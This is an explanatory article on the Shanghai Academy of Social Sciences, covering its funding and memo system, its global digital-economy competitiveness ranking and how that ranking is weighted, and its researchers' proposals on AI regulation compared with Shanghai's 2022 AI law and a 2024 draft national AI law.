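# The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its research on AI governance

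## The academy and the units that study AI

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (SASS, 上海社会科学院) is a research institute and think tank in central Shanghai, founded in 1958. Its researchers study the social sciences and humanities and advise the city's government on policy. Some of them work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, ethical rules and institutions that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. These researchers are spread across several institutes that mainly study other subjects.

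The Institute of Economics began in 1956 as a Shanghai institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and joined the newly formed SASS in September 1958, according to the institute's *2026 Unit Budget*. SASS's *2026 Departmental Budget* lists a headquarters and 15 institutes: world economy, economics, applied economics, law, literature, history, philosophy, Chinese Marxism, religion, urban and population development, sociology, world China studies, international studies, journalism, and information.

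The headquarters lists seven official functions in its *2026 Unit Budget*. The first is research on the theory of socialism with Chinese characteristics, the second is applied policy research, and the others include postgraduate teaching. Its departments include a research office, a separate think-tank office and an office for international cooperation, alongside Communist Party departments for organisation and propaganda. On Think Tanks, an international directory of policy institutes, lists Wang Dezhong as the academy's leader for 2024 and 2025, and Quan Heng for 2023. The directory last updated that record in March 2025, so it would not reflect any later change. Reference pages that still list Zhang Daogen as president are out of date.

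Shanghai's municipal government supervises the academy and provides most of its funding. According to its *2025 Final Accounts*, SASS took in 614.7 million yuan that year, 78% of it public money. Nearly all the rest, 132.5 million yuan, was earned income, mainly from research projects. The 2026 budget totals 734.5 million yuan, with 493.9 million, or 67%, from public funds. The 2025 accounts are the safer guide to how much the academy depends on the city, because the lower share in the 2026 budget rests on a forecast of 240.6 million yuan in earned and other income, far more than the academy recorded in 2025.

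SASS is not a branch of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing, though readers often confuse the two, and a statement by one does not indicate the position of the other. CASS is the national academy, a ministry-level body that answers to the State Council, China's central government. The State Council set it up in 1977, 19 years after Shanghai had its own academy. The two academies are funded separately. SASS reports its accounts as a department of the Shanghai government, while CASS publishes its own, most recently in its *2025 Final Accounts* (2026).

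### How research reaches officials

The academy's stated aim in the 2026 budget is to be a think tank that Shanghai's Party committee and government can trust, use and rely on, and cannot do without. The budget's targets show in unusually concrete terms how the academy's researchers try to achieve this.

Much of the work starts with a project that a public body wants done. Higher authorities assign some tasks directly, and the Institute of International Studies sets aside money for such tasks. Researchers compete for other projects, and the academy aims to win at least 60 at the national, provincial or municipal level in 2026. The Institute of Applied Economics has the longest record of this kind of work. According to its *2026 Unit Budget*, it led the drafting of Shanghai's first economic development strategy, a national key project of 1986, and studied the opening of Pudong, the city's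 eastern development zone, in the 1990s. By 2016 the academy had joined the first group of pilot institutions in a national programme for "high-end" think tanks, which gave it standing beyond Shanghai.

A finished study may be too long for a busy official, so researchers condense their advice into an internal memo (专报). A senior leader who finds the memo interesting may write a comment or instruction on it (批示). Chinese think tanks prize these comments, and SASS counts them. Under its main research programme, worth 15.6 million yuan in 2026, the academy wants at least 40 memos to receive comments from leaders of provincial or ministerial rank or above. Under a second programme, worth 12 million yuan, the target is at least 50. Some memos may count towards both targets, so the two figures should not be added. Shanghai ranks as a province, so comments from the city's own top leaders qualify.

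Individual institutes also have targets. The history institute aims for at least one memo that receives a leader's comment, and the journalism institute hopes that at least one of its results will receive one. These targets show what the academy rewards, but they are weaker evidence of its influence, because the goals may not have been met and a leader can comment on a memo without changing any policy. Outsiders can rarely check whether a goal was met or a comment changed policy, since the memos stay internal.

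Blue books, the public counterpart to the memos, are research institutes' periodic book-length reports, each on one subject and usually with data and policy advice. For example, according to the Institute of Sociology's *2026 Unit Budget*, the institute produces one on Shanghai's social development every year with the institutes for religion and for urban and population development. The academy's ranking of national digital economies is a similar regular, data-heavy publication. Anyone can read and criticise a blue book, so blue books are far more useful than the memos for judging the academy's work.

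The academy also reaches a wider audience through newspaper articles and panel discussions. Its second programme has a target of at least 25 articles in mainstream media in a year. In a 2020 panel discussion published in *Wenhui Daily*, *What Should the Future "Smart City" Look Like?*, the academy researcher Ding Botao argued that digital city services must be usable and affordable for ordinary people, and asked planners to pay special attention to the elderly. Ding also suggested seeking funding beyond government and companies, and pointed to a Shanghai neighbourhood that had organised its own smart system and paid for it from property-management funds.

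Hui Zhibin, a SASS professor who works on cyber-security, argued in a *Wenhui Daily* panel on national security (2024) that data now moves so freely between sectors and across borders that a security failure online can spread into finance, politics or military affairs. Regulators therefore need, in Hui's view, to treat the parts as one system. Such pieces tend to work within official policy, offering advice on how to carry it out more often than open dissent. In the commentary *Thoughts on China's Push for Digital Infrastructure*, Hui (2020) credited Beijing with "wisdom and determination to turn crises into opportunities".

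The academy's Institute of World China Studies helps prepare the Shanghai Forum of the World Conference on China Studies, which the institute's *2025 Unit Budget* describes as a national platform for academic outreach and public diplomacy.

Two other gatherings matter more for AI, and their names are easy to mix up. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) takes place in Shanghai every year. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation, started by China and based in Beijing, that also publishes reports on internet and AI governance. Outside institutions write some of those reports, so the name on the cover may not be that of the institution that did the research. For example, Wei Chenguang, Wu Shuyan and colleagues at the research institute of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, wrote *Pooling Strength for the Joint Governance of AI* (2025), which appeared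 under the World Internet Conference's think-tank cooperation programme.

### Foreign exchanges and the FBI's allegation

SASS staff made 86 trips abroad in 39 delegations in 2025, and the academy received 219 foreign guests, according to its accounts for the year. Spending on travel abroad fell by 19% from 2024, to 2.8 million yuan. The academy attributes the fall to fewer academic exchanges.

The FBI, the US agency responsible for domestic counter-intelligence, has alleged that Chinese intelligence used SASS to find possible sources, which matters to foreign scholars who take part in these exchanges. In the June 2017 *Criminal Complaint* against Kevin Mallory, the FBI agent Stephen Green (2017) wrote that the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security had a close relationship with SASS. Since at least 2014, the FBI had assessed that the branch used SASS employees to spot and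 assess possible sources, and that its officers posed as SASS staff. The US Department of Justice (2017) repeated the claim about cover identities in *Virginia Man Arrested and Charged With Espionage*. Mallory was a former US government employee and contractor who had once held a top-secret clearance. In early 2017 a recruiter approached him on social media and introduced him to a man who said he worked for SASS. Mallory met the man in Shanghai that March and April, and by his own account received $25,000 in cash. The FBI later found four documents, three of them classified, on a messaging device the man had given him. A US jury convicted Mallory in 2018. Green gave detailed evidence against Mallory but none for the wider assessment of SASS, and the complaint does not establish whether the man in Shanghai really worked there. Neither US document includes a reply from the academy or the Chinese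 government. A SASS business card does not prove whom its holder works for, and foreign visitors with access to sensitive information have good reason to check. The allegation is not evidence about the quality of the academy's research, and Green's affidavit records that the FBI has described SASS as a leading think tank and a "distinguished academic institution".

### The Institute of Information Studies

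Of the academy's 15 institutes, the Institute of Information Studies (信息研究所) is the closest to digital policy. It gathers and analyses information for policy-makers. The fullest public account of the institute, its *2020 Unit Budget*, is now several years old. It lists four functions: *qingbao* research, advice on decisions, knowledge services and the transmission of information. *Qingbao* (情报) can mean intelligence in the sense of spying, but Chinese librarians and information scientists use it for collecting and analysing published material. The second sense fits here because the institute refers to *qingbao* in the social sciences and pairs it with academic information services.

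In 2020 the institute had ten internal units: seven research centres, two editorial departments and an office. The centres covered information resource management, electronic government, knowledge management, foreign social-science information, information on overseas talent, information on the Belt and Road (China's programme of infrastructure and trade abroad), and information security. One editorial department handled a digest of foreign social science, and the other a publication called *UNPAN-AP*. No centre had AI in its name. The subject fit best in the centres for electronic government, which deals with how officials use digital systems, and information security, which deals with how those systems fail.

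The budget for that year was 18.8 million yuan, of which 14.8 million was public money from the city and 4 million was the institute's own income. The public money covered all salaries, pensions and running costs, which left only 1.5 million yuan of it for projects. The institute's own income all went to projects and covered 72% of their cost.

| Institute of Information Studies, 2020 budget | Public money (million yuan) | Own income (million yuan) |
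|---|---|---|
| Staff, including pensions | 11.4 | 0 |
| Running costs | 1.8 | 0 |
| Projects | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Total | 14.8 | 4.0 |

The academy-wide budget for 2026 gives no separate total for the institute. It describes the institute's work as collecting and analysing "major strategic information" as well as academic information, a phrase that puts the needs of policy-makers first. The institute has 500,000 yuan of public money for research projects that year and hopes to win at least four national, provincial or municipal grants.

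### Internet governance, law and philosophy

The Institute of Journalism, founded in 1985, also studies the internet. One of its five full research centres is an Internet Governance Research Centre. According to its *2026 Unit Budget*, the institute runs a research base on the international governance of cyberspace for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator. The base gives SASS a formal tie to the regulator, which has a leading part in writing China's rules on AI services. The institute is small, with a budget of 14.2 million yuan for 2026, and its listed fields include media law and "intelligent communication", the use of AI in media.

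It is unclear whether SASS also has an academy-wide internet research centre. The 2020 budget of the information institute and the 2026 budgets of the headquarters and the journalism institute list no unit of that name. However, the journalism institute distinguishes its full centres from two that have no formal structure of their own, and a centre of the second kind elsewhere in the academy could easily be missing from the budget lists. The centre's founding date, head and relation to the information institute are also undocumented. The 2020 commentary by Hui identifies him only as a professor at the academy.

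Two older disciplines, law and philosophy, cover legal and ethical questions about AI. The Institute of Law publishes the journal *Political Science and Law* (政治与法律) and has 672,000 yuan in project money for 2026, which pays for the journal, books, fieldwork and seminars for young scholars. The Institute of Philosophy is the academy's base for work on ethics. Its entry in the 2026 budget, which can be identified only by its position in the list, allocates 570,000 yuan and calls for at least eight papers in top-tier journals.

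Economists at the academy also study AI, mostly as an industry or a tool. The Institute of Applied Economics is examining the international competitiveness of the AI industry in 2026, one of ten projects that share 480,000 yuan. At the Institute of Economics, Qi Lin leads a project that uses explainable AI, meaning models whose reasoning people can inspect, to trace how financial trouble spreads and warn of it early.

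## How the academy ranks digital economies

The academy's *Global Digital Economy Competitiveness Development Report* (全球数字经济竞争力发展报告) ranks countries by the strength of their digital economies, meaning the industries that make digital technology and the business that depends on it. The first edition appeared in 2017. Tang Ming reported for the Shanghai news site Kankanews that Wang Zhen, then a vice-president of SASS, led the project and that a team at the Institute of Information Studies compiled the index.

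The latest edition with a clear public record is the 2021 volume, which came out in 2022. Wang Zhen, Hui Zhibin, Xu Limei, Zhao Fuchun and Wang Yingbo wrote it. Zhang Yifan and Xu Xianchun (2024) still relied on that volume when they compared 15 such measures in *A Review of Research on Digital Economy-Related Indices and Indicator Systems*. The academy may have published later editions. Either way, the ranks given here are too old to show which country leads in 2026.

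The academy scores each country on four components: digital infrastructure, digital industry, digital innovation and digital governance. Zhang and Xu explain that it treats the first three as the pillars of a country's competitiveness and governance as what keeps the system running.

### From indicators to a single score

The ranking is a composite index: one score made by rescaling several indicators and combining them with chosen weights. Rescaling comes first because the raw figures have different units, and a number of patents cannot sensibly be added to a percentage of internet users. A common method gives the lowest country on each indicator 0 and the highest 100:

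rescaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose internet use runs from 40% of the population in the lowest country to 90% in the highest. A country at 65% then scores 50. The compilers multiply each rescaled score (s) by its weight (w) and add up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Zhang and Xu count 22 basic indicators in the academy's ranking, grouped under 11 broader ones, which make up the four components. The compilers have to choose weights at every level. Neither Zhang and Xu nor the press coverage gives the full list of indicators, the weights or the rescaling method, so outsiders cannot use these accounts to recalculate the ranking.

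Zhang and Xu do name four of the 22 indicators, and all four are themselves indices that other organisations compile:

- the World Economic Forum's Networked Readiness Index, which covers access to digital technology and its effects, and draws on surveys of companies;
- the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms;
- the UN's E-Government Development Index;
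- a national digital competitiveness index by the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and Renmin University's school of statistics.

Using finished indices saves the academy much data collection, but it also means accepting the choices other people made in building them. The UN's e-government index, for example, already includes a score for telecoms infrastructure. If the academy also counts networks under its own infrastructure component, a country with good networks is credited twice for them. Zhang and Xu also warn that the academy depends on outside bodies that may not publish regularly. The World Economic Forum stopped updating its index after 2016, a year before the academy's first edition. Later editions must have used old figures, a successor index or a substitute, but it is unclear which.

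The academy's ranking is poor evidence of any country's standing in AI. None of its four known inputs is an AI index. The other 18 may include something on AI, such as patents or computing power, but there is no public evidence that they do. By contrast, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, made AI one of four technology headings in its 2020 connectivity index, beside broadband, cloud computing and the "internet of things" (everyday objects with network connections).

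### What the published scores reveal about the weights

Although the weights are missing, the first edition contains a strong clue. Tang reported all four of China's component scores for 2017, along with its total of 62.07. The simple average of the four matches that total to two decimal places:

(50.30 + 84.10 + 58.92 + 54.97) ÷ 4 = 62.07

Equal weights are by far the simplest explanation. Weights of 50% for innovation, 20% for industry and 15% for each of the other two would also produce 62.07, but they would be an odd choice for a team that describes infrastructure, industry and innovation as three pillars.

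The 2018 edition, which ranked 50 countries, provides a much weaker test. The United States scored 84.24 and China 63.05, according to China Banking News' *China's Digital Economy the World's 2nd Most Competitive*, with Singapore 2.74 points behind China, at 60.31. The United States scored around 85 on all four components. China did so on only one, almost certainly industry, and scored between 55 and 65 on the others. Equal weights would put China's total somewhere between these limits:

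- lowest: (85 + 55 + 55 + 55) ÷ 4 = 62.5
- highest: (85 + 65 + 65 + 65) ÷ 4 = 70

The published total of 63.05 falls near the bottom of the range, but many other weighting schemes would also produce totals within it. If the strong component scored exactly 85, its weight could have been anything from almost nothing to about 27%.

The choice of weights matters because China's lead over Singapore was small. If the four components had equal weights, China's three weaker ones must have averaged about 55.7. Cutting industry's weight from 25% to 15% and dividing the difference among the other three would then have lowered China's total by about 2.9 points, enough to erase its lead. Singapore's total would probably have risen, since industry was a weak spot for such a small country. China's second place in 2018 therefore depended on a judgement about how much industry should count, which reasonable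 people could have made differently.

Even with equal weights, a component has more influence on the final ranking when countries' scores on it are further apart. In 2017 China's infrastructure score of 50.30 ranked third in the world, while its higher innovation score of 58.92 ranked only 19th. Most countries must have had very low infrastructure scores, far behind the United States, which scored above 80.

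### China's place from 2017 to 2021

The United States came first in all five editions from 2017 to 2021. China was second in 2017 and 2018, third in 2019 and 2020, and second again in 2021. Press reports sometimes give the year of the data and sometimes the year of the edition. China Daily's *World's top 10 most competitive digital economies* listed China as third "in 2018", but was describing the 2019 edition.

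Singapore overtook China in the 2019 edition, but it is unclear why. The academy was using newer data and may also have changed its indicators or weights, though the coverage mentions no change of method. The set of countries may have changed earlier, since the academy collected data from more than 120 countries for the first edition and later ranked 50. Under the rescaling method described above, adding or removing a country with the highest or lowest value on an indicator can change other countries' scores.

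This is a reason to be careful with the claim, which Chinese newspapers repeated, that China was closing in on the United States every year. The gap shrank from 23.82 points to 21.19 between the first two editions, but over 60% of that change came from a 1.65-point drop in the American score. China gained only 0.98 points. The American drop could reflect a real decline, a change in the data or the rescaling.

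China also rose in the industry ranking. In 2017 it was second, with 84.10 to America's 88.93. Zhao (2021) reported in *China's digital economy competitiveness 3rd in world* that by the January 2021 edition China was first in industry by a large margin, but third overall. The academy still saw room for improvement in innovation, governance and infrastructure.

That edition also ranked cities and companies. New York, Boston, London, Singapore and Tokyo were the top five cities. Beijing came eighth and Shanghai twelfth, both up on the year before. The academy said European cities were strong in innovation and talent, and that cities in Asia's emerging economies were working to improve their infrastructure. The United States ranked first for the competitiveness of its companies, followed by Japan and China. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Facebook were among the top 15 companies.

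More recent city rankings come from other organisations. In July 2026 the Global Digital Economy Cities Alliance named Beijing, Tokyo, Singapore, New York and London as the leading cities across all its measures, according to *Global cities led by Beijing, Tokyo, Singapore, New York and London* (2026). The two rankings use different methods, so comparing them cannot establish whether Beijing has advanced since 2021, though it may well have.

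### Why other rankings disagree

In 2018, when the academy placed China second, the Swiss business school IMD placed it 30th. IMD's *Despite challenge from Asia, "The West" leads in digital* (2018) covered 63 economies, and its top five were the United States, Singapore, Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland. China ranked 65th that year in the UN's e-government index, an input to the academy's ranking. In 2017, China ranked 80th in the ITU's index of communications technology.

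Much of the difference probably comes from how the compilers treat size. In IMD's table (2018), Singapore scored 99.4 to America's 100. In the academy's ranking, Singapore was almost 24 points behind, partly because a small country cannot build digital industries on the same scale. An index that rewards large markets and companies will favour China and the United States, while one that measures how well the average person or firm is connected will favour rich, small countries.

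The academy's 2017 report put China's digital economy at $3.8 trillion and America's at $11 trillion, yet China's industry score was 95% of America's. Growth or the strength of individual companies must have counted as well as size. *Gigante vs gigante China e EUA competem pelo imperio digital*, from Porto Business School, reports that China rose in IMD's ranking from 30th in 2018 to 22nd in 2019 and 15th in 2021.

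The TIMG index is a closer comparison because its four dimensions (technology, infrastructure, market and governance) are much like the academy's. It covers 106 economies from 2013 to 2021 and came out in May 2023, as Yang (2023) reported in *China has market advantage in developing digital economy*. China ranked eighth overall for 2021, behind economies including the United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to a China Daily article on the index.

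| China's rank | SASS, 2017 edition | TIMG, for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (TIMG: market) | 2nd | 2nd |
| Infrastructure | 3rd | 3rd |
| Innovation (TIMG: technology) | 19th | 15th |
| Governance | 17th | 41st |
| Overall | 2nd | 8th |

The two rankings cover different years and countries, so the table is only a rough check. The two teams agree closely on three of the four components, though this is hard to see from the overall ranks of second and eighth. Both found that the country had a huge digital market and good infrastructure but was weaker at innovation. They disagree about governance, and about how far strength in one area should make up for weakness in another.

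Two other Chinese studies support parts of these findings. *G20国家数字经济发展水平测度及中国的提升策略* (Chen Weiguang, Zhang Jiawei and Liu Bin, 2023) measured the digital economies of the G20 countries from 2010 to 2020 and also found that China was strong in digital industry and the United States in the conditions for innovation. *Research on the Development Level and Standardization Construction of China's Digital Economy* (Zhang Jinmei, 2026) studied the top 20 countries in TIMG's 2023 ranking and concluded that China's development was still uneven.

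The Key Laboratory of Big Data Strategy (2020), in its *Big Data Blue Book*, ranked China second for digital competitiveness, one place higher than the academy did around that time. The laboratory's ranking covered the G20, which doesn't include Singapore. Without Singapore, China would be second in the academy's list too. The city rankings do conflict, as the laboratory ranked Beijing fifth and Shanghai eighth.

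Zhang and Xu trace such conflicts to researchers' disagreement over what the digital economy is. Some count only the technology sector, others add the use of digital tools in the rest of the economy, and still others include the effects on society and government. An index of network access and an index of online public services can therefore both be accurate and still rank the same country very differently. Most compilers also choose weights subjectively. Compilers revise their indicators to keep up with new technology, which makes each edition more relevant but comparisons over time less reliable.

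Zhang and Xu class the academy's index among the broadest of the 15 measures. They note that its results for China and the United States closely follow the two countries' economic development, and take this as a sign of its wide coverage. This reading is generous, because an index could produce the same two ranks just by giving large economies higher scores. Policy-makers would learn little from a measure that mostly repeats the ranking of countries by GDP.

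### What a governance score says about AI rules

The "governance" component sounds closest to AI policy, but it is easy to misread. The two known inputs that fit it best are the UN's e-government index and the ITU's cybersecurity index. The UN index combines online public services, telecoms infrastructure and human capital. The ITU index rests mainly on questionnaires about a country's cybersecurity laws, technical measures, organisations, training and international cooperation. A government with excellent online tax returns and a capable cybersecurity agency could do well on both without having any rules on AI.

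China's 17th place in 2017 and its 41st place in TIMG therefore do not measure the quality of its AI regulation. To judge AI rules, a researcher would need to know which systems they cover, who enforces them, how often, and whether people harmed by a system can get a remedy. A single number conveys this poorly. Ranking countries on governance also requires an agreed definition of good governance, and one government may want strict controls on content while another wants strong protection from the state.

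Newer rankings at least address AI governance directly. IMD's World Digital and AI Ranking of November 2026 assesses the capacity of 70 economies to develop, adopt, deploy and govern digital technology and AI, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong ranks 4th in Asia in digital, AI competitiveness* (2026). It has a separate heading for the regulatory framework, on which Hong Kong was in the top ten. But IMD looks for governance that produces "sustained economic and societal value", which is different from assessing whether the rules make AI safe or fair.

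Indices are still useful. Zhang and Xu point out that they cover more of the digital economy than an output figure does and are easier to grasp than a full set of national accounts. They can also make weaknesses hard to ignore. In 2017 the academy told Chinese readers that China ranked 19th in innovation and 17th in governance, and called for more research spending, better training and stronger institutions. This was useful criticism from a body that the Shanghai government funds, and it came from the component ranks, since China's flattering overall rank of second would not have prompted it.

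The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ranks countries on each indicator separately in its Going Digital Toolkit. It does not combine the results into an overall score, because countries differ in their culture, society and economy. The academy could keep its overall ranking and still offer much of the same benefit by publishing all 22 indicators with their weights, so that readers who disagree with its choices could try their own.

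## Advice on AI law, ethics and Shanghai's policy

Ding Botao is an associate researcher at the Institute of Information Studies, where the academy compiles its ranking. In February 2022 Ding published an essay in *Wenhui Daily* on how Shanghai could become a leading centre of the AI industry. Ding wrote that companies wanted to innovate, the public wanted protection from risk, and the city had to find a balance that every side could accept. Ding also warned against putting the technology first and letting people misuse it, and against being so cautious that the industry stalls.

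### Trials, insurance and shared governance

Ding says Shanghai has plenty of places to use AI, but institutional barriers make it hard for companies to bring new products to market. Ding proposes sorting products by risk. Low-risk products would get quick licences and registration, and government bodies and state-owned companies would buy them first to encourage other buyers. Companies would test riskier products on a small scale in particular areas, and the city would allow wider use once the technology had matured.

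A small trial can reveal faults while they can do only a little harm. This is true of self-driving cars, which a company can keep to certain streets, but much less true of software that anyone can reach online. Ding was writing nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Hui Zhibin's warning that online failures can spread between sectors is a good reason to doubt that a trial in one district will always stay small. Early buying by public bodies has a different weakness. Residents usually can't choose another benefits office the way they can refuse a new phone, and a city that has paid for a system has a reason to overlook its faults.

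Fear of accidents also holds companies back. Ding notes that an AI accident quickly becomes a public controversy, which puts pressure on officials as well as the company. Ding proposes insurance that covers every stage of a product's life. If a self-driving car injured someone, the insurer would pay whether the fault lay with the driver, the carmaker, the developer of the driving system or the company running the network. Ordinary motor insurance generally does not cover harm caused by a defect in the car itself. Ding would supplement the insurance with a compensation fund, an idea taken from the EU's efforts to develop its robotics industry.

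This is Ding's best proposal, because an injured person would not have to work out which of four parties made the mistake before getting any money. But insurance can make companies careless. An insurer that pays regardless of fault needs to be able to recover the money from the company responsible, or at least charge higher premiums to companies with bad records, and Ding discusses neither. Insurers would also struggle to price a new product that has no accident record. Ding does not say who would pay into the fund. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as a leak of medical records.

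Ding traces the wider conflict over AI to different priorities: companies care about profit, the public about safety and the government about fairness. An industry that ignores any of these priorities will not develop well for long, so Ding wants government, companies, research institutions and the public to govern AI together. The technology also adds to the conflict, because modern AI learns from large data sets in ways that even its developers may not be able to explain, which makes people more afraid of it. Ding thinks developers, users and regulators can settle their differences only by talking to each other directly and often.

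Some fears of opaque systems are justified, though talking can correct mistaken ones. Developers who can't explain how a system reaches its decisions will find it hard to show that it is safe, however often they meet the public. Ding also doesn't say who decides when the parties disagree. A company can take its investment elsewhere and the government can refuse a licence, while the public can only object. Ding rightly points out that many earlier technologies caused alarm at first and that people developed safeguards as they used them, but those safeguards often arrived only after people had been hurt.

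### How Shanghai's 2022 regulation compares

Seven months after the essay, the city adopted a law on the same subject, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), which took effect on 1 October that year. Much of what Ding wanted has some counterpart in the law.

| Subject | Ding's essay | Shanghai's regulation |
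|---|---|---|
| Low-risk AI | Fast licensing and registration | Disclosure in advance and control afterwards, for medium-risk AI too |
| High-risk AI | Trials in limited areas before wider use | An official list and compliance reviews |
| Public buyers | Government bodies and state-owned companies buy first | They take the lead in using AI from an official list of demonstration uses |
| Insurance | Pays out whoever is at fault | Encouragement for policies from research to use, with no rule on fault |
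| Compensation fund | Yes | No |
| Shared governance | Government, companies, researchers and the public | Two expert committees |

Ding and the regulation differ most on risky products. Ding would limit where companies use them, while the regulation has officials review whether each one is necessary, legitimate and controllable. The regulation also directs the city to explore "sandboxes", supervised trials under relaxed rules, which are closer to Ding's idea. It does not define high risk, and Article 65 leaves the details to later measures by the city government, so companies could not tell from the regulation alone which products would need a review.

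The regulation's insurance provisions are weaker than Ding's plan. Under Article 36, the city encourages insurers to develop products for AI and supports companies that buy them, but nobody has to sell or buy a policy. A person injured by an uninsured company's product would be no better off under these provisions, a gap that Ding's fund might have filled.

The rules on public buying, by contrast, go further than Ding proposed. Article 47 lets public bodies, with approval, buy innovative products without an open tender even when the price would normally require one. This helps young companies that could not win against established suppliers, but it also removes competition when officials most need to compare an untested product with the alternatives.

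The overlap does not show that Ding influenced the law. The regulation credits no advisers, and Ding may partly have been building on the city's existing plans, as a researcher at a city-funded academy naturally would. Ding's title puts "Shanghai highland" in quotation marks, which suggests that the phrase was already a slogan, and Article 4 of the regulation uses the same phrase for the city's goal. Ding may also have sent officials a fuller version of the advice in one of the academy's internal memos.

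### Ethical limits and who enforces them

The regulation covers specific wrongs more than Ding does. Article 67 forbids AI products and services that endanger public safety, violate users' privacy or discriminate against them by race, gender, age, occupation or religion. It also bans using algorithms for unlawful price discrimination or consumer fraud. Employers who use AI to hire, promote or schedule workers may not set discriminatory conditions. Providers of AI-based public services must consider the needs of groups such as the elderly and disabled people, and offer them alternatives where necessary. Ding had asked for much the same attention to the elderly in the 2020 panel on smart cities.

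An expert committee on AI ethics writes guidelines, assesses risks in areas such as health and public safety, and advises government departments, but the regulation gives it no power to stop a product. A separate committee advises the city on AI strategy, and its experts come from universities, research institutions, companies and other organisations. The regulation doesn't reserve a place for ordinary residents on either committee. SASS researchers would qualify for both, though it is unclear whether any have served.

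Shanghai's economy and information technology department plans and promotes the AI industry while also leading work on lists of what AI researchers and companies may not do, a difficult combination. Developers whose algorithms affect the public interest may submit reports to the department, among other authorities, explaining in plain language how the algorithms work. Such reports would help with the opacity that worried Ding, but they are voluntary. Officials may also list minor violations that they will handle through guidance and interviews instead of punishment. This is sensible for a new company that makes an honest mistake, but it leaves a resident harmed by the mistake with little recourse, since the regulation sets out no specific right to an explanation or to a decision by a human.

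### Drafts of a national AI law

Legal scholars have proposed such rights for the whole country. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (March 2024), would let people demand an explanation if an AI system may significantly affect their interests. They could also reject a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human involvement. These rights would address the public's weak position better than Ding's call for dialogue, because a person could use them without first persuading a company or an official. The draft would also help developers by letting them train AI on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differed from the material's original purpose and did not unreasonably harm the owner.

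None of the draft's seven authors came from SASS. Six worked at universities and one at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry. One of the six, Han Xuzhi, was from another Shanghai institution, the East China University of Political Science and Law, whose Digital Rule of Law Institute published the draft on its social media account.

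CASS led a separate scholars' draft, and it is unclear whether anyone from SASS contributed.

The 2024 draft also suggests that Ding's similarities with Shanghai's regulation are weak evidence that Ding influenced it. Zhang and colleagues encourage insurance for AI, want public bodies to prioritize safe and reliable AI products, and call for the government, society and the public to govern AI together. Ding had recommended versions of all three in 2022. Since the group included nobody from the academy, the simplest explanation is that these ideas were common among Chinese policy specialists, and Shanghai's legislators could easily have found them without reading Ding.

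The evidence that the regulation influenced the scholars is stronger. Article 16 of the regulation calls for industry bodies to draw up a catalogue of recommended AI models and guidelines on sharing the benefits when models are transferred. Article 17 of the national draft contains both provisions in nearly the same words. The two texts also use similar language about giving small companies access to public computing power and publishing lists of places where AI could be used. The scholars probably borrowed from Shanghai, unless both groups drew on the same earlier document. Advice that changes the city's rules can therefore also influence national proposals, which gives researchers at a municipal academy some reason to write about local policy.

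### Shanghai's plans in 2026

On 24 July 2026, Shanghai's Party committee adopted a policy document on making the city a hub for AI development and governance. Gao Qiqi, a professor at Fudan University, discussed it in Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026). Gao describes Shanghai's 2022 regulation as China's first provincial-level law on AI, and recommends sandboxes in selected districts. Shanghai had promised to explore sandboxes four years earlier, so Gao's advice suggests that they are still less common than the regulation's drafters hoped.

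Ding treats innovation and protection from risk as competing goods that the city must balance, while Gao argues that each helps the other. Gao's main example is the American company Anthropic, whose research on how AI models work internally has, in Gao's view, also helped it build better models. One successful company is weak support for a general rule, and a safety test that delays a product still costs its maker money. But Gao raises a possibility that Ding leaves out, which is that a regulator who asks for better testing may get a product that is both safer and more useful.

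Gao also wants Shanghai to publish indices of AI governance that investors and government buyers could consult. If SASS compiled them, it would have even more reason to publish the indicators and weights than it does for the digital-economy ranking, because a company could lose contracts over its score.

More recently, Zhao Xuemei, a researcher at the academy's Institute of Information Studies, forecast in China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026) that the next few years will bring breakthroughs in using AI throughout industry. The article names humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces among the fields in which Shanghai should lead. It also reports that the city's AI industry grew from 134 billion yuan in 2018 to 637 billion in 2025, and that 169 large AI models registered in Shanghai have passed the regulator's checks. The academy's Party propaganda department reposted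 the article under the label "think-tank voices", with Zhao's name in the headline. Zhao's forecast contains no advice on making these technologies safe.

### WAIC and institutions with similar names

China Daily published Zhao's comment on the last day of WAIC 2026, but this does not show that SASS took part in the conference. It is unclear whether the academy has organised a session or released research at WAIC.

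Fudan University's role is much easier to trace. Its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was launched at the opening ceremony of WAIC 2025, according to Chen's *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026). Chen Zhimin is the centre's executive director and a vice-president of the university. On 17 July 2026, at a forum during WAIC 2026, the centre and the Fudan Development Institute released the centre's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026). Gao is a research fellow at the centre. Because the centre belongs to Fudan, its reports and Gao's recommendations are not the academy's.

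Institutions from outside Shanghai also use the conference. The China University of Political Science and Law, where Zhang Linghan, a scholar involved in the 2024 draft, works, held a policy forum with UNESCO at WAIC 2025. He (2025) reported in *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* that the forum launched a map of AI rules around the world and a platform for research on how countries can coordinate their regulation.

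The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies is also a separate think tank, although SASS has its own Institute of International Studies. The two organisations are especially easy to confuse in the case of Ding's essay, because *Wenhui Daily* printed it on the same page as an article by Yang Jian, then a vice-president of the Shanghai Institutes. Yang wrote about technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different companies work together. A company that owns patents on a standard can profit whenever others use it, so Yang wanted Shanghai to become a centre for writing international standards and to persuade Belt and Road countries to recognise Chinese ones. Some of these standards would cover social ethics as well as engineering. Ding was instead concerned with how Shanghai should manage AI at home. A third article on the page, also about standards, came from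 the Shanghai International Studies University.

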